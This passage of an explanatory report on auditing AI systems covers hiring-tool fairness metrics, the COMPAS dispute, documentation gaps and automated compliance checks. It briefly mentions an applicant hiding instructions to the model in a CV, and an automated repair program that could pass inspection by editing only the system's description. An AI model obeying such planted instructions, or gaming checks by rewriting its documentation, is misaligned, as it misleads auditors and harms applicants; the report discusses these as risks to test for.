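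Some requirements suit one method much better than the others. An auditor can test the logging duty in Article 12 in a few minutes by submitting a dummy application and looking for the log entry. Human oversight is harder to test, because the auditor must find out whether recruiters question the ranking, and interviews reveal only what recruiters believe they do. Buscemi and colleagues suggest evaluating oversight measures under stress, which for the hiring tool could mean slipping obviously wrong scores into a busy recruiter's list and counting how many the recruiter catches.

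### The impact ratio

Fairness in hiring is one of the few areas where auditors have both a widely used measure and a threshold. The measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. New York City's law on automated hiring tools also uses the impact ratio.

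Suppose 200 men and 50 women apply for warehouse jobs through the hiring tool, and 60 men and 11 women score above the cut-off. The men's selection rate is 30% and the women's is 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73, and the tool fails. If one more woman had scored above the cut-off, the women's rate would have been 24% and the ratio exactly 0.80, so the tool would have passed.

One applicant could change this verdict, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. If the auditor treats these 250 people as a sample of everyone the tool might score, the usual method calculates the interval from the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/11 − 1/50 + 1/60 − 1/200), or about 0.29. This gives a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 0.42 to 1.29. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at less than half the men's rate, or one that slightly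 favours women. If the selection rates and the proportion of women stayed the same, the auditor would need more than 10,000 applicants before the whole interval fell below 0.80.

An auditor needs the interval to draw conclusions about the tool, because chance alone could produce a gap this large in a small group. If the auditor only wants to know what happened to these 250 people, it is enough to report that the ratio was 0.73 and that 39 women did not get through.

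The four-fifths rule also doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a decades-old American document under which an employer can defend a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, an auditor could still calculate the ratio but would need another reason for choosing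 0.80 as the threshold.

### What missing data do to the verdict

The calculation so far assumes that the employer knows every applicant's sex. If another 25 applicants left that question blank and five of them scored above the cut-off, the auditor could leave out all 25 and still report 0.73, but the true figure would depend on their sex.

| Who the 25 applicants are | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
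|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60 of 200 (30.0%) | 11 of 50 (22.0%) | 0.73 |
| The five selected are men, the 20 others women | 65 of 205 (31.7%) | 11 of 70 (15.7%) | 0.50 |
| The five selected are women, the 20 others men | 60 of 220 (27.3%) | 16 of 55 (29.1%) | 1.07 |

Fewer than a tenth of the applicants lack this piece of metadata, but the result can still range from a serious failure to a comfortable pass. In the last row, women have the higher rate, so the official impact ratio would be the men's, at 0.94.

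Both extremes are unlikely. If the 25 resembled the other applicants, 20 would be men and five would be women, with four men and one woman above the cut-off. The ratio would then be 0.75, which is still a failure. But the auditor can't verify that assumption and has reasons to doubt it. For example, women who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

The confidence interval also does not account for the missing answers, because it reflects only chance variation in sampling. If the auditor calculates an interval for each extreme case and takes the outer limits, the range widens to about 0.28 to 1.70. Collecting more applications would narrow the intervals, but if a tenth of the new applicants also left the question blank, the uncertainty about who they are would remain.

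Official demographic data may also become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report their workforce by race and sex. These reports give outsiders a rough idea of whom a company hires, although they cover employees rather than applicants and so would not have resolved the 25 blanks.

### One dataset, two verdicts

Even complete data would not settle whether a system is fair if people disagreed about how to define fairness. In the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, both sides had the scores and the outcomes but defined fairness differently.

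ProPublica obtained the data for Broward County, Florida, through public records requests. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that ProPublica counted 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as high risk. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again within two years, the share COMPAS had labelled high-risk (the false positive rate) was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, according to *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019).

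According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that about the same proportion of defendants labelled high-risk were arrested again, whatever their race. The false discovery rate, the share of high-risk labels that turned out to be wrong, was therefore roughly equal across racial groups.

Both findings can be true because the groups had different rearrest rates. An invented example makes this easier to see.

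| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 25 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| Labelled high-risk and arrested again | 40 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk but not arrested again | 10 | 5 |
| False discovery rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool gives that label to 80% of the people in each group who were arrested again. But among people who were not arrested again, those in Group A are three times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in Group B. The tool would pass under Northpointe's definition and fail under ProPublica's.

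Better engineering would not generally satisfy both sides. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites a 2017 proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that equal predictive values and equal error rates are incompatible when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), the only exceptions are a tool that predicts perfectly and groups with identical outcome rates, both exceedingly rare. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter cut-off for Group A, but a high-risk label would then correspond to a different likelihood of the outcome in each group.

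*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) used another definition, comparing how often COMPAS labelled each group high-risk with how often members of that group reoffended. By this measure, the tool was harsher on Black defendants, which supports ProPublica's conclusion.

The choice of definition depends partly on whose interests count most. A judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same for every defendant, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares more about the risk of being wrongly labelled high-risk. An auditor has no technical way to choose between the definitions, so a law or standard has to specify the measure, or the auditor has to report several and explain what each one means.

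The choice is narrower for the hiring tool, because an auditor can't calculate a false positive rate or its equivalent without outcomes for rejected applicants. The auditor can calculate the impact ratio from decisions and group membership alone, which partly explains its appeal, but a tool whose scores differed between groups for a good reason would also fail that test.

### Auditing as an estimate of risk

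Vadlamani and colleagues propose a different way to reach a verdict. They treat a requirement such as fairness as a constraint, and the audit as a statistical estimate of the risk that the deployed system violates that constraint. The auditor keeps updating the estimate while the system is in use, and somebody intervenes if the risk exceeds an acceptable level. An audit succeeds if its results lead to an updated model that keeps the risk under control. Their position paper does not test this approach in a real audit.

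In the hiring example, suppose the constraint is that, in the long run, the tool selects women at no less than 80% of the men's rate. If 11 of 50 women score above the cut-off, a simple approximation that assumes nothing in advance about the true ratio gives a 62% chance that the tool violates the constraint. If 12 women do, the chance is 50%. Under the four-fifths rule, that one applicant changes the result from fail to pass. The risk estimate reflects the evidence much better because it changes only slightly.

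Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and with small samples that decision can determine the result. Suppose 60 of 200 men score above the cut-off, and the regulator passes the tool only if the chance of a violation is below 5%. At least 18 of the 50 women would then have to score above it, which is 36% of the women compared with 30% of the men. If the regulator instead fails the tool only when the chance of a violation is above 95%, the tool would fail only if six or fewer women scored above the cut-off. For any number from seven to 17, the result would depend on whether the company or the auditor has the burden of proof.

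Repeating a check makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who tests a compliant tool every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the checks are independent. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for sequences of decisions that can control the overall error rate. One method they discuss, conformal fairness, requires the audit data to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning roughly that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. That condition may no longer hold if the employer starts recruiting in a new region.

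Statistics can't determine which constraint an auditor should test. Using the same auditing software on COMPAS, Vadlamani and colleagues confirmed ProPublica's claim with the false positive rate and Northpointe's with the false discovery rate. Fairness has candidate constraints, such as the four-fifths rule, but Vadlamani and colleagues write that much safety research still works on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

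That principle is a poor basis for an estimate. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, and one finds four unsafe answers while the other finds 19. Each figure has a confidence interval, but neither interval accounts for the reviewers' disagreement about what "unsafe" means. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest learning from environmental and financial law, where specialists have written narrow definitions for particular uses. A chatbot maker could, for instance, agree with a regulator on a list of drug interactions that the chatbot must always mention. An auditor could test the chatbot against that list, though the list would cover only a small part of what people mean by a safe chatbot.

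## How much of the needed documentation exists?

Nobody knows how many companies hold a complete version of the technical file that Annex IV describes. Companies don't have to write one for a hiring tool until December 2027, and the files will go to authorities rather than the public. Researchers have instead mostly studied the documents developers publish, the accounts of people who prepare for audits, and governments' lists of their own AI systems. A company may well hold more than it publishes, so the published documents set a lower limit on what exists.

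### What the largest developers publish

The most detailed count covers developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), like the model company in the hiring example. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. This third edition of the index was still the latest in early December 2026.

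The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources, using an AI agent as a second searcher. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. Companies received points for disclosing specific enough information, regardless of how good their practices were, so a developer that published a very poor test result would still get the point.

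The companies scored 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, far ahead of Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. The next lowest averages were for usage (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact after release (29%). Companies scored much higher on the release process (69%) and on safeguards for the businesses and users who rely on the model (75%).

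Some of the individual indicators matter directly to an auditor of the hiring tool.

| Information about the model | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes | 13 |
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| The other models it was derived from | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Measurements of how well safety measures work | 3 |
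| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The gap in the last row makes the test scores in the second row harder to interpret, because a model that saw the test questions during training may score well from memory, and no company published enough for an outsider to check. The change logs in the first row may also be insufficient. Wan and colleagues name six companies, including Amazon and Meta, that publish a change log but no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. They warn that a firm building on such a model may struggle to make sure it is using the right version. The tool company, for example, could know that the model changed in the spring but not which version scored a particular CV.

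These results are already somewhat old. They cover the flagship models that companies chose as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. They also predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's documentation duties. Wan and colleagues expected the Act's mandatory public summary of training content to raise scores in later editions, but no later edition exists to test this.

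More recent evidence suggests that the gap in information about usage has narrowed. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 documents to track 13 organisations. The nonprofit found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and on its possible effects on jobs. It also found that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are, and this information is closer to what a compliance auditor needs.

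### Did transparency fall?

The average score in the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Most of the drop in 2025 has explanations other than companies becoming more secretive.

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. Many also became stricter. For example, developers could previously earn a point with an incomplete description of what a model can do, but the 2025 edition required a list of the capabilities they had specifically optimised in the later stages of training.

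The set of companies also changed. Based on published scores, the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Their average fell by six points, while the headline figure fell by 17. The remaining 11 points come from the change in membership, because five of the 2024 companies left and the four newcomers averaged less than 22.

Even the six points are hard to interpret, because all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Some of that gap probably reflects reluctance to disclose anything, and some reflects facts that an outsider can't find. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, reports that 30% of all the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from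 74% the year before.

Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published the prohibited behaviours for Llama 2 in a technical report but released no such report for Llama 4. Other companies disclosed more, and IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16 on the stricter test. The index is better evidence for these individual changes than for an industry-wide collapse in transparency.

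### Model cards

The tool company could also have downloaded a free model and run it on its own computers. For such models the main document is usually the model card, and nearly every popular model has one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, as of 11 January 2026.

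| What came with the model | Models, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card in any form | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

Even when a model has a card, the card may contain very little. The researchers searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of generative AI risks and found words about harmful bias in 183 of them. An auditor of a hiring tool would find nothing about bias in the cards of nearly two-thirds of these models. The other third may not help much either, because a keyword search also counts sentences like "this model may produce biased output". Chae and colleagues criticize this kind of disclaimer, which gives no test method or observed failure.

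The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a model card covered, but the developer mattered a great deal. For example, cards from Meta and Google used more of the safety vocabulary than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. User demand therefore doesn't seem to produce better documentation, at least among models that are already popular.

The cards are especially weak on where a model came from. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or on an older model's judgements of which answers are better, but Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in a standard way. If the older model rated CVs with foreign names slightly lower, the new one could do the same, and the tool company would have no way of knowing where to look.

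Licences specify who may use a model and for what, but they can conflict with a company's other documents. Alibaba has a usage policy that restricts how Qwen may be used, but it releases most of the models under a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool was permitted to use Qwen could reach opposite answers depending on which document they read. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites research showing that a model's licence can also change when people copy the model between repositories.

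An auditor must also check that a document covers the model being audited. *ES-Trace* (2026), a method for auditing what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of code-writing models, follows each reference in a model's documentation and checks which model or release the linked document covers. Indices that score a developer or project generally don't check this, so a developer could score well because of a good report on an earlier model.

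### AI agents

Documentation is thinner for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or processing invoices with little human involvement. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They used only public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries related to safety (56%).

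AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and that there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy, only four had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. About a quarter responded, only four of them substantively, so documents may exist for some of the blank entries that nobody pointed out. The selection rules and most of the questions have changed since an earlier edition, which covered 2024, so exact comparisons are difficult. Staufer and colleagues note, however, that both editions found shortcomings in safety transparency and that new qualifying agents are appearing at an increasing rate.

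The 2025 edition distinguishes two kinds of missing entry that other studies combine. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that the item doesn't exist. The distinction matters to an auditor because an unpublished safety test is a reason to ask for the results, while a test that never took place may be a violation.

### What companies can reconstruct about themselves

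Studies of published documents can't reveal what companies have in their own files. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU who work with those files, each for about an hour, between April and December 2025. Ten built or managed data systems in fields such as banking, retail and health, and four worked in legal and compliance roles at audit firms. All had some experience with regulation, mostly EU privacy law. The researchers also described three hypothetical situations, including preparing for an audit, and asked what the interviewees' teams would realistically do.

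Interviewees said they could produce some evidence, such as accuracy checks, a few bias tests or a basic account of where the data came from. Many admitted they couldn't connect these into a continuous record from data collection to the working system. One data engineer could show only "what we tested last month, not what happened in every step of the pipeline." A data scientist at a bank said recreating the full history of a dataset would mean getting information from five teams and seven tools.

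The records that did exist were often inconsistent. Teams kept notes in their code repository, in working notebooks and on internal wikis, and nothing ensured that the three still matched as the data changed. Version-tracking software recorded what had changed but not why. When somebody later had to justify a field in a model, staff worked out the reason by hand, which the bank's data scientist called "detective work we shouldn't have to do". The same person spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report explaining the technical work in plain language.

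Responsibility was just as unclear. At one company, the data team thought the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, while the lawyers thought the data team had them under control. In some firms, teams treated legal approval of the first design as permission to do as they liked until the next major review. A tool company that worked this way could launch with an accurate technical file that was misleading a year later.

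Interviews with fourteen people can't establish how common any of this is. Wang and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and events, most worked for large companies, and the researchers had no access to internal systems to check their accounts. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also didn't apply yet, so some of these firms may improve their records before those duties take effect. But several interviewees worked in banking, where auditors and regulators have long demanded records, and a small firm selling hiring software is unlikely to keep better ones.

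### Lists of AI systems in use

Auditors need to know that a system exists before they can ask for its records, and public bodies have difficulty even establishing which systems exist. New York is the best-documented case because the state comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, has examined both the city and the state.

In 2023, Comptroller Tom DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in New York City's agencies. His office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three original recommendations. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies used. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were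 voluntary.

The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March 2026 had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully, using more AI, or both. Without an independent count, the city can't tell how many tools are missing from the list.

The state government had similar problems. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes a 2025 audit in which the comptroller judged central guidance and oversight of AI use at four state agencies "inadequate". *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) adds that only the Department of Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring review, and that the department lacked specific procedures to enforce it. The department disputed some of the findings but agreed to make changes.

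The state has since published its first inventory. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported using AI in a way that could "directly impact the public". The low number raised concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous. For example, if an agency used the hiring tool to rank applicants for office jobs, one official might list it because applicants are members of the public, while another might leave it out because they consider recruitment an internal matter.

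An incomplete inventory also biases any audit that starts from it. A random sample of 20 systems from the inventory supports conclusions only about listed systems, and the agencies that forgot to report a tool may well be the ones that supervise their tools least.

### Why records are missing

A blank looks the same to an outsider whatever caused it, but the causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Example from the hiring tool | Would a legal power to demand documents help? |
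|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | The tool company didn't save the scoring instructions it used in March | No |
| It got lost between companies | The tool company has the score and the model company has its list of updates, but nobody linked the two | Only if both still have their part |
| A company keeps it secret | The model company knows what was in its training data but won't say | Yes |
| The form prevents comparison | One tool's file reports agreement with recruiters, and a competitor's reports correlation with job performance | Only together with a common format |

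Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, though the studies give examples of all four.

Some documentation is missing because nobody recorded the information. Interviewees told Wang and colleagues that data quality work is largely invisible and seldom rewarded, so teams do it when an audit or an incident forces them to. One engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only "when something goes wrong". Missing records may also explain some blanks in the transparency index. None of the 13 developers disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions, but the index doesn't show which of them had measured it.

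Some documentation is missing because the information doesn't pass from one company to another. IBM and Writer, two of the most open developers, say they lack information from their business customers about how much those customers use the models and for what. A developer that trains its model on rented computers may depend on the cloud company for energy figures. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because most agents run on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, with other companies' software built around it. The AI Agent Index notes that individual developers often control only some of the inputs and processes.

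Engineers have proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of every model, dataset and software component in a system. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* cites research finding that such lists are hard to produce because the required data are missing. A standard format would not solve this problem where upstream companies never passed on the information.

Some of the needed documentation exists, but companies keep it secret. The best evidence for this comes from 2025, when researchers sent companies their draft results. The companies then clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators on average, and scores rose by about ten points. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that had written their own report earned a point. Some of the companies' answers were already public but hard to find, and the companies published others for the first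 time.

Companies disclose information in forms that prevent comparison. In 2024, Meta disclosed that it had trained a model on 16,000 chips of one type. In 2025, it disclosed 7.38 million hours of computing on another type, but not the number of chips, so readers can't tell whether it used more chips the second time. Partnership on AI found that companies also report environmental impacts in different ways, and concluded that standards are crucial. IBM published a score of 0.85 for discrimination on a safety test in which higher is better. An auditor can't compare that score with a competitor's result on a different test, or convert it into an impact ratio for job applicants.

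### The case for secrecy and the replies

Companies most often defend secrecy as a way to protect trade secrets. In the transparency index, Anthropic gave the same standard sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued more specifically that the amount of training compute, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could give competitors an idea of its approach.

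Wan and colleagues reply that such pressures can't explain the range of scores, because companies in the same industry make very different choices. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosures about the inputs to its model, including the cost (about $10 million), while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose all of this and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence that the largest developers could do so without harming their business, since a company that has spent far more on training has more to protect. The companies thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

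The trade-secret argument is also much stronger for some facts than for others. A competitor might learn something from the exact mixture of training data, but it seems unlikely to gain anything from knowing how Amazon numbers its model versions. Amazon explained its numbering in 2024 but declined to in 2025.

Google's other reason is security. It argues that attackers could use details about training data to plant material on the internet that corrupts a future model, and could use technical details to reverse-engineer a model. Wan and colleagues point out that eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their models from theft. They believe companies can do this at the level of detail the index requires with little or no loss of security. That is a fair reply to the general claim that openness is dangerous, but it doesn't address the specific concern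 about poisoned data. A developer could partly address that concern by describing older data or broad categories rather than listing current sources.

Legal risk probably matters too, although companies are less keen to mention it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing risk tests could make it easier for injured customers to sue. By contrast, every company in the index publishes its terms of use, which can help the company defend itself in court.

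A company has an understandable interest in not creating evidence that could be used against it in court. But the people who might sue are often those the rules are supposed to protect. If a hiring tool gave women lower scores, a rejected applicant would need the same test results that exposed the company to a lawsuit.

Customers can sometimes overcome this reluctance. The four developers in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risk. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. It still suggests that a tool company should ask for documentation before signing a contract, while the model company still wants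 its business.

### What a regulator can get

Most of these objections concern publication, and they are much weaker when the reader is a regulator bound by confidentiality. The AI Office can demand technical documentation that competitors and claimants never see. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, so a low score in the transparency index doesn't mean that a company has broken the Act. The EU's code of practice for these developers only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document.

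Companies seem to be moving towards private disclosure. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on giving information privately to selected recipients, while progress on public disclosure is uneven. Regulators may therefore come to know much more than public indices suggest. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much more, because they can't see whether the private files are complete or anyone has checked them.

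The shift does little to help the employer's auditor or the rejected applicant, who won't see the private files. Even an authority can obtain only documentation that someone has written.

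## Can the missing records be produced automatically or after the fact?

Software can cheaply produce many of the missing records while a company builds and runs its system. Recovering them afterwards works much less well, because most of what an auditor needs describes a moment that has passed. Automatic records also raise a trust problem, because the company under audit usually controls the software that writes them.

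### What a record for auditors contains

A metadata scheme is a list of fields that everyone fills in the same way, so that people and programs can compare the entries. *Auditing AI Systems* (Adams, Eslamnejad and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early scheme for AI audits, adapted from Learning Object Metadata, a standard for describing teaching materials. A teacher can use a Learning Object Metadata record to check a worksheet's language, the age group it suits and who owns the rights. The adapted version, AI-LOM, describes an AI component and records where people may use it, so a developer can check whether a new use is allowed.

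The hiring tool needed this field because the employer used it on phone photographs of CVs, which the tool company had never tested it on. The table shows an example record for the tool, including some fields besides the bounds of use.

| Field | Entry for the hiring tool | Can someone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | CV scorer 3.2, released 3 March | Yes, from the release history |
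| Permitted use | Contract with the model company allows recruitment | Yes, from the contract |
| Bounds of use | Typed CVs in English, office jobs | Partly. The company can set bounds today, but that doesn't show what it had decided in March |
| Rented model | Exact version identifier | Only if one of the two companies logged it |
| Scoring instructions | Full text of version 17 | Only if the tool company saved it |
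| Test results | 74% agreement with recruiters on 300 CVs | The company can repeat the test only while the same model is available |
| Approval | Who approved the release, when and why | An email may show who and when. The reason often depends on memory |
| Each score | CV, score, settings and time | No. Running the CV again produces a new score |

The fields that can be recovered after the fact are mostly those that somebody had another reason to keep, such as a contract. Old scoring instructions are less likely to be recoverable, because nobody needs them once the new ones work.

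*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that developers on Hugging Face, the model repository, leave more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method empty. The paper tries to infer the missing entries from clues in the description of each model's structure. An auditor could use such clues to establish that one model probably descends from another. But only the owner can grant a licence, so the auditor would still need to confirm any inferred licence with the owner.

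Later schemes put the records in formats that programs can read. *AI Cards* (2024) does this for descriptions of AI systems and their risks, and *AICat* (2025) extends a common format for data catalogues to AI systems and models, with fields tied to the AI Act's annexes. If the hiring tool's bounds were recorded in such a format, the employer's software could warn a recruiter who uploads a photograph. *AICat* notes that someone still has to issue guidelines on which fields are mandatory.

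### Records that software writes during development

Companies usually release software through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, test and install each new version. The pipeline can log the data, code and approvals behind a release, and block the release if a required item is missing.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that records the training step. A developer supplies the data, a starting model and the settings, and the platform trains the model. It records the inputs, the software environment and the results, calculates a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file), and signs the record. Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

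Vandendriessche and colleagues contrast this with programs that assemble a record from whatever a developer has uploaded, which can't detect whether the developer trained on something else. Their own platform avoids the problem by not letting developers run their own code, so it handles only a few simple kinds of model. It also doesn't check the data's quality, so a biased dataset in the right format gets the same valid signature as a good one.

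*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues for automating the whole process because AI systems change too fast for people to keep assessing them by hand. In its design, a program called the Inspector diagnoses violations, another called the Mechanic repairs them, and the Inspector then runs again. If a relevant fact is missing or out of date, the Inspector may pass a system that breaks the rules. The paper calls verifying facts from untrusted sources an open problem, and it offers a research plan rather than working software. Letting the Mechanic edit documentation as well as code and data seems risky, because a badly designed one could get the hiring tool through inspection by changing only its description.

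In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built working checks that turn the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, and its rule on marking generated content, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. The checks run before release, at release and while the system is in use, and each result goes into an evidence store under the article it concerns. Paul and Nandy start from seven gaps where, in their view, rules written for predictive AI fit badly with text-generating AI.

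| Gap | How it could arise in the hiring tool | What the checks look for |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs vary | The same CV scores 41 today and 47 tomorrow | Logs detailed enough to reconstruct each input |
| Origin of training data | The tool company never saw the rented model's data | The model company's public summary, and full records for the tool company's own data |
| Small updates | New scoring instructions change the ranking, but may not count as a substantial modification | A fresh evaluation after such changes |
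| Oversight at speed | The tool ranks 500 people before a recruiter opens the list | Human approval before irreversible actions, and sampled review elsewhere |
| Robustness | An applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV | Attack tests with a declared pass rate |
| Unforeseen abilities | The model begins to infer age from graduation dates | Monthly probes for new capabilities |
| Bias in free text | The written explanations are more cautious about women | Differences in wording when only the person described changes |

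Several checks need a number that the Act doesn't supply. For resistance to attacks, Paul and Nandy use this formula:

required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop the provider declares acceptable, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. If the tool company claimed 96%, allowed a drop of three points and had a floor of 90%, its tool would have to reach 93%. The evidence store keeps all three numbers with their sources, so an auditor can dispute them. However, a company that claimed only 92% would have to reach 90%, so a company can lower its required rate by claiming less, though not below the floor.

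Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing texts. The checks found the same 12 problems that legal and engineering experts had found when auditing both systems by hand. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours with the checks instead of 72 by hand, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing what the checks had flagged. In one case, the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. The share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, while the system's fact sheet stayed the same.

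The test covered only two systems, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the problems are violations only on their own reading of the Act. A pass-or-fail result can also depend on an easily overlooked choice, such as what "detect" means. The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day and staff reviewed 50. Under the check, this was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. But if "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews a day would be enough. Measuring a small change in average quality could take many more.

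### Can a language model find what is missing?

Pipelines help only the companies that install them. An auditor could ask a language model to read existing files and list the gaps. The published tests of this approach are encouraging but small.

The largest study, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), tests how well language models judge technical files. It used a language model to write 120 excerpts from files for invented high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and told it to include violations in about two-thirds of them. Three people from a group of six with legal training read each excerpt and scored its probable compliance with one article of the EU AI Act from 1 to 5. Ten models then scored the same excerpts. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert score on 113 of them. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

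The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and one excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that gives that excerpt the median score of 5 still disagrees with one of the experts. Some models were also too lenient, which is a worse error in an audit than being too strict. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 2% lower.

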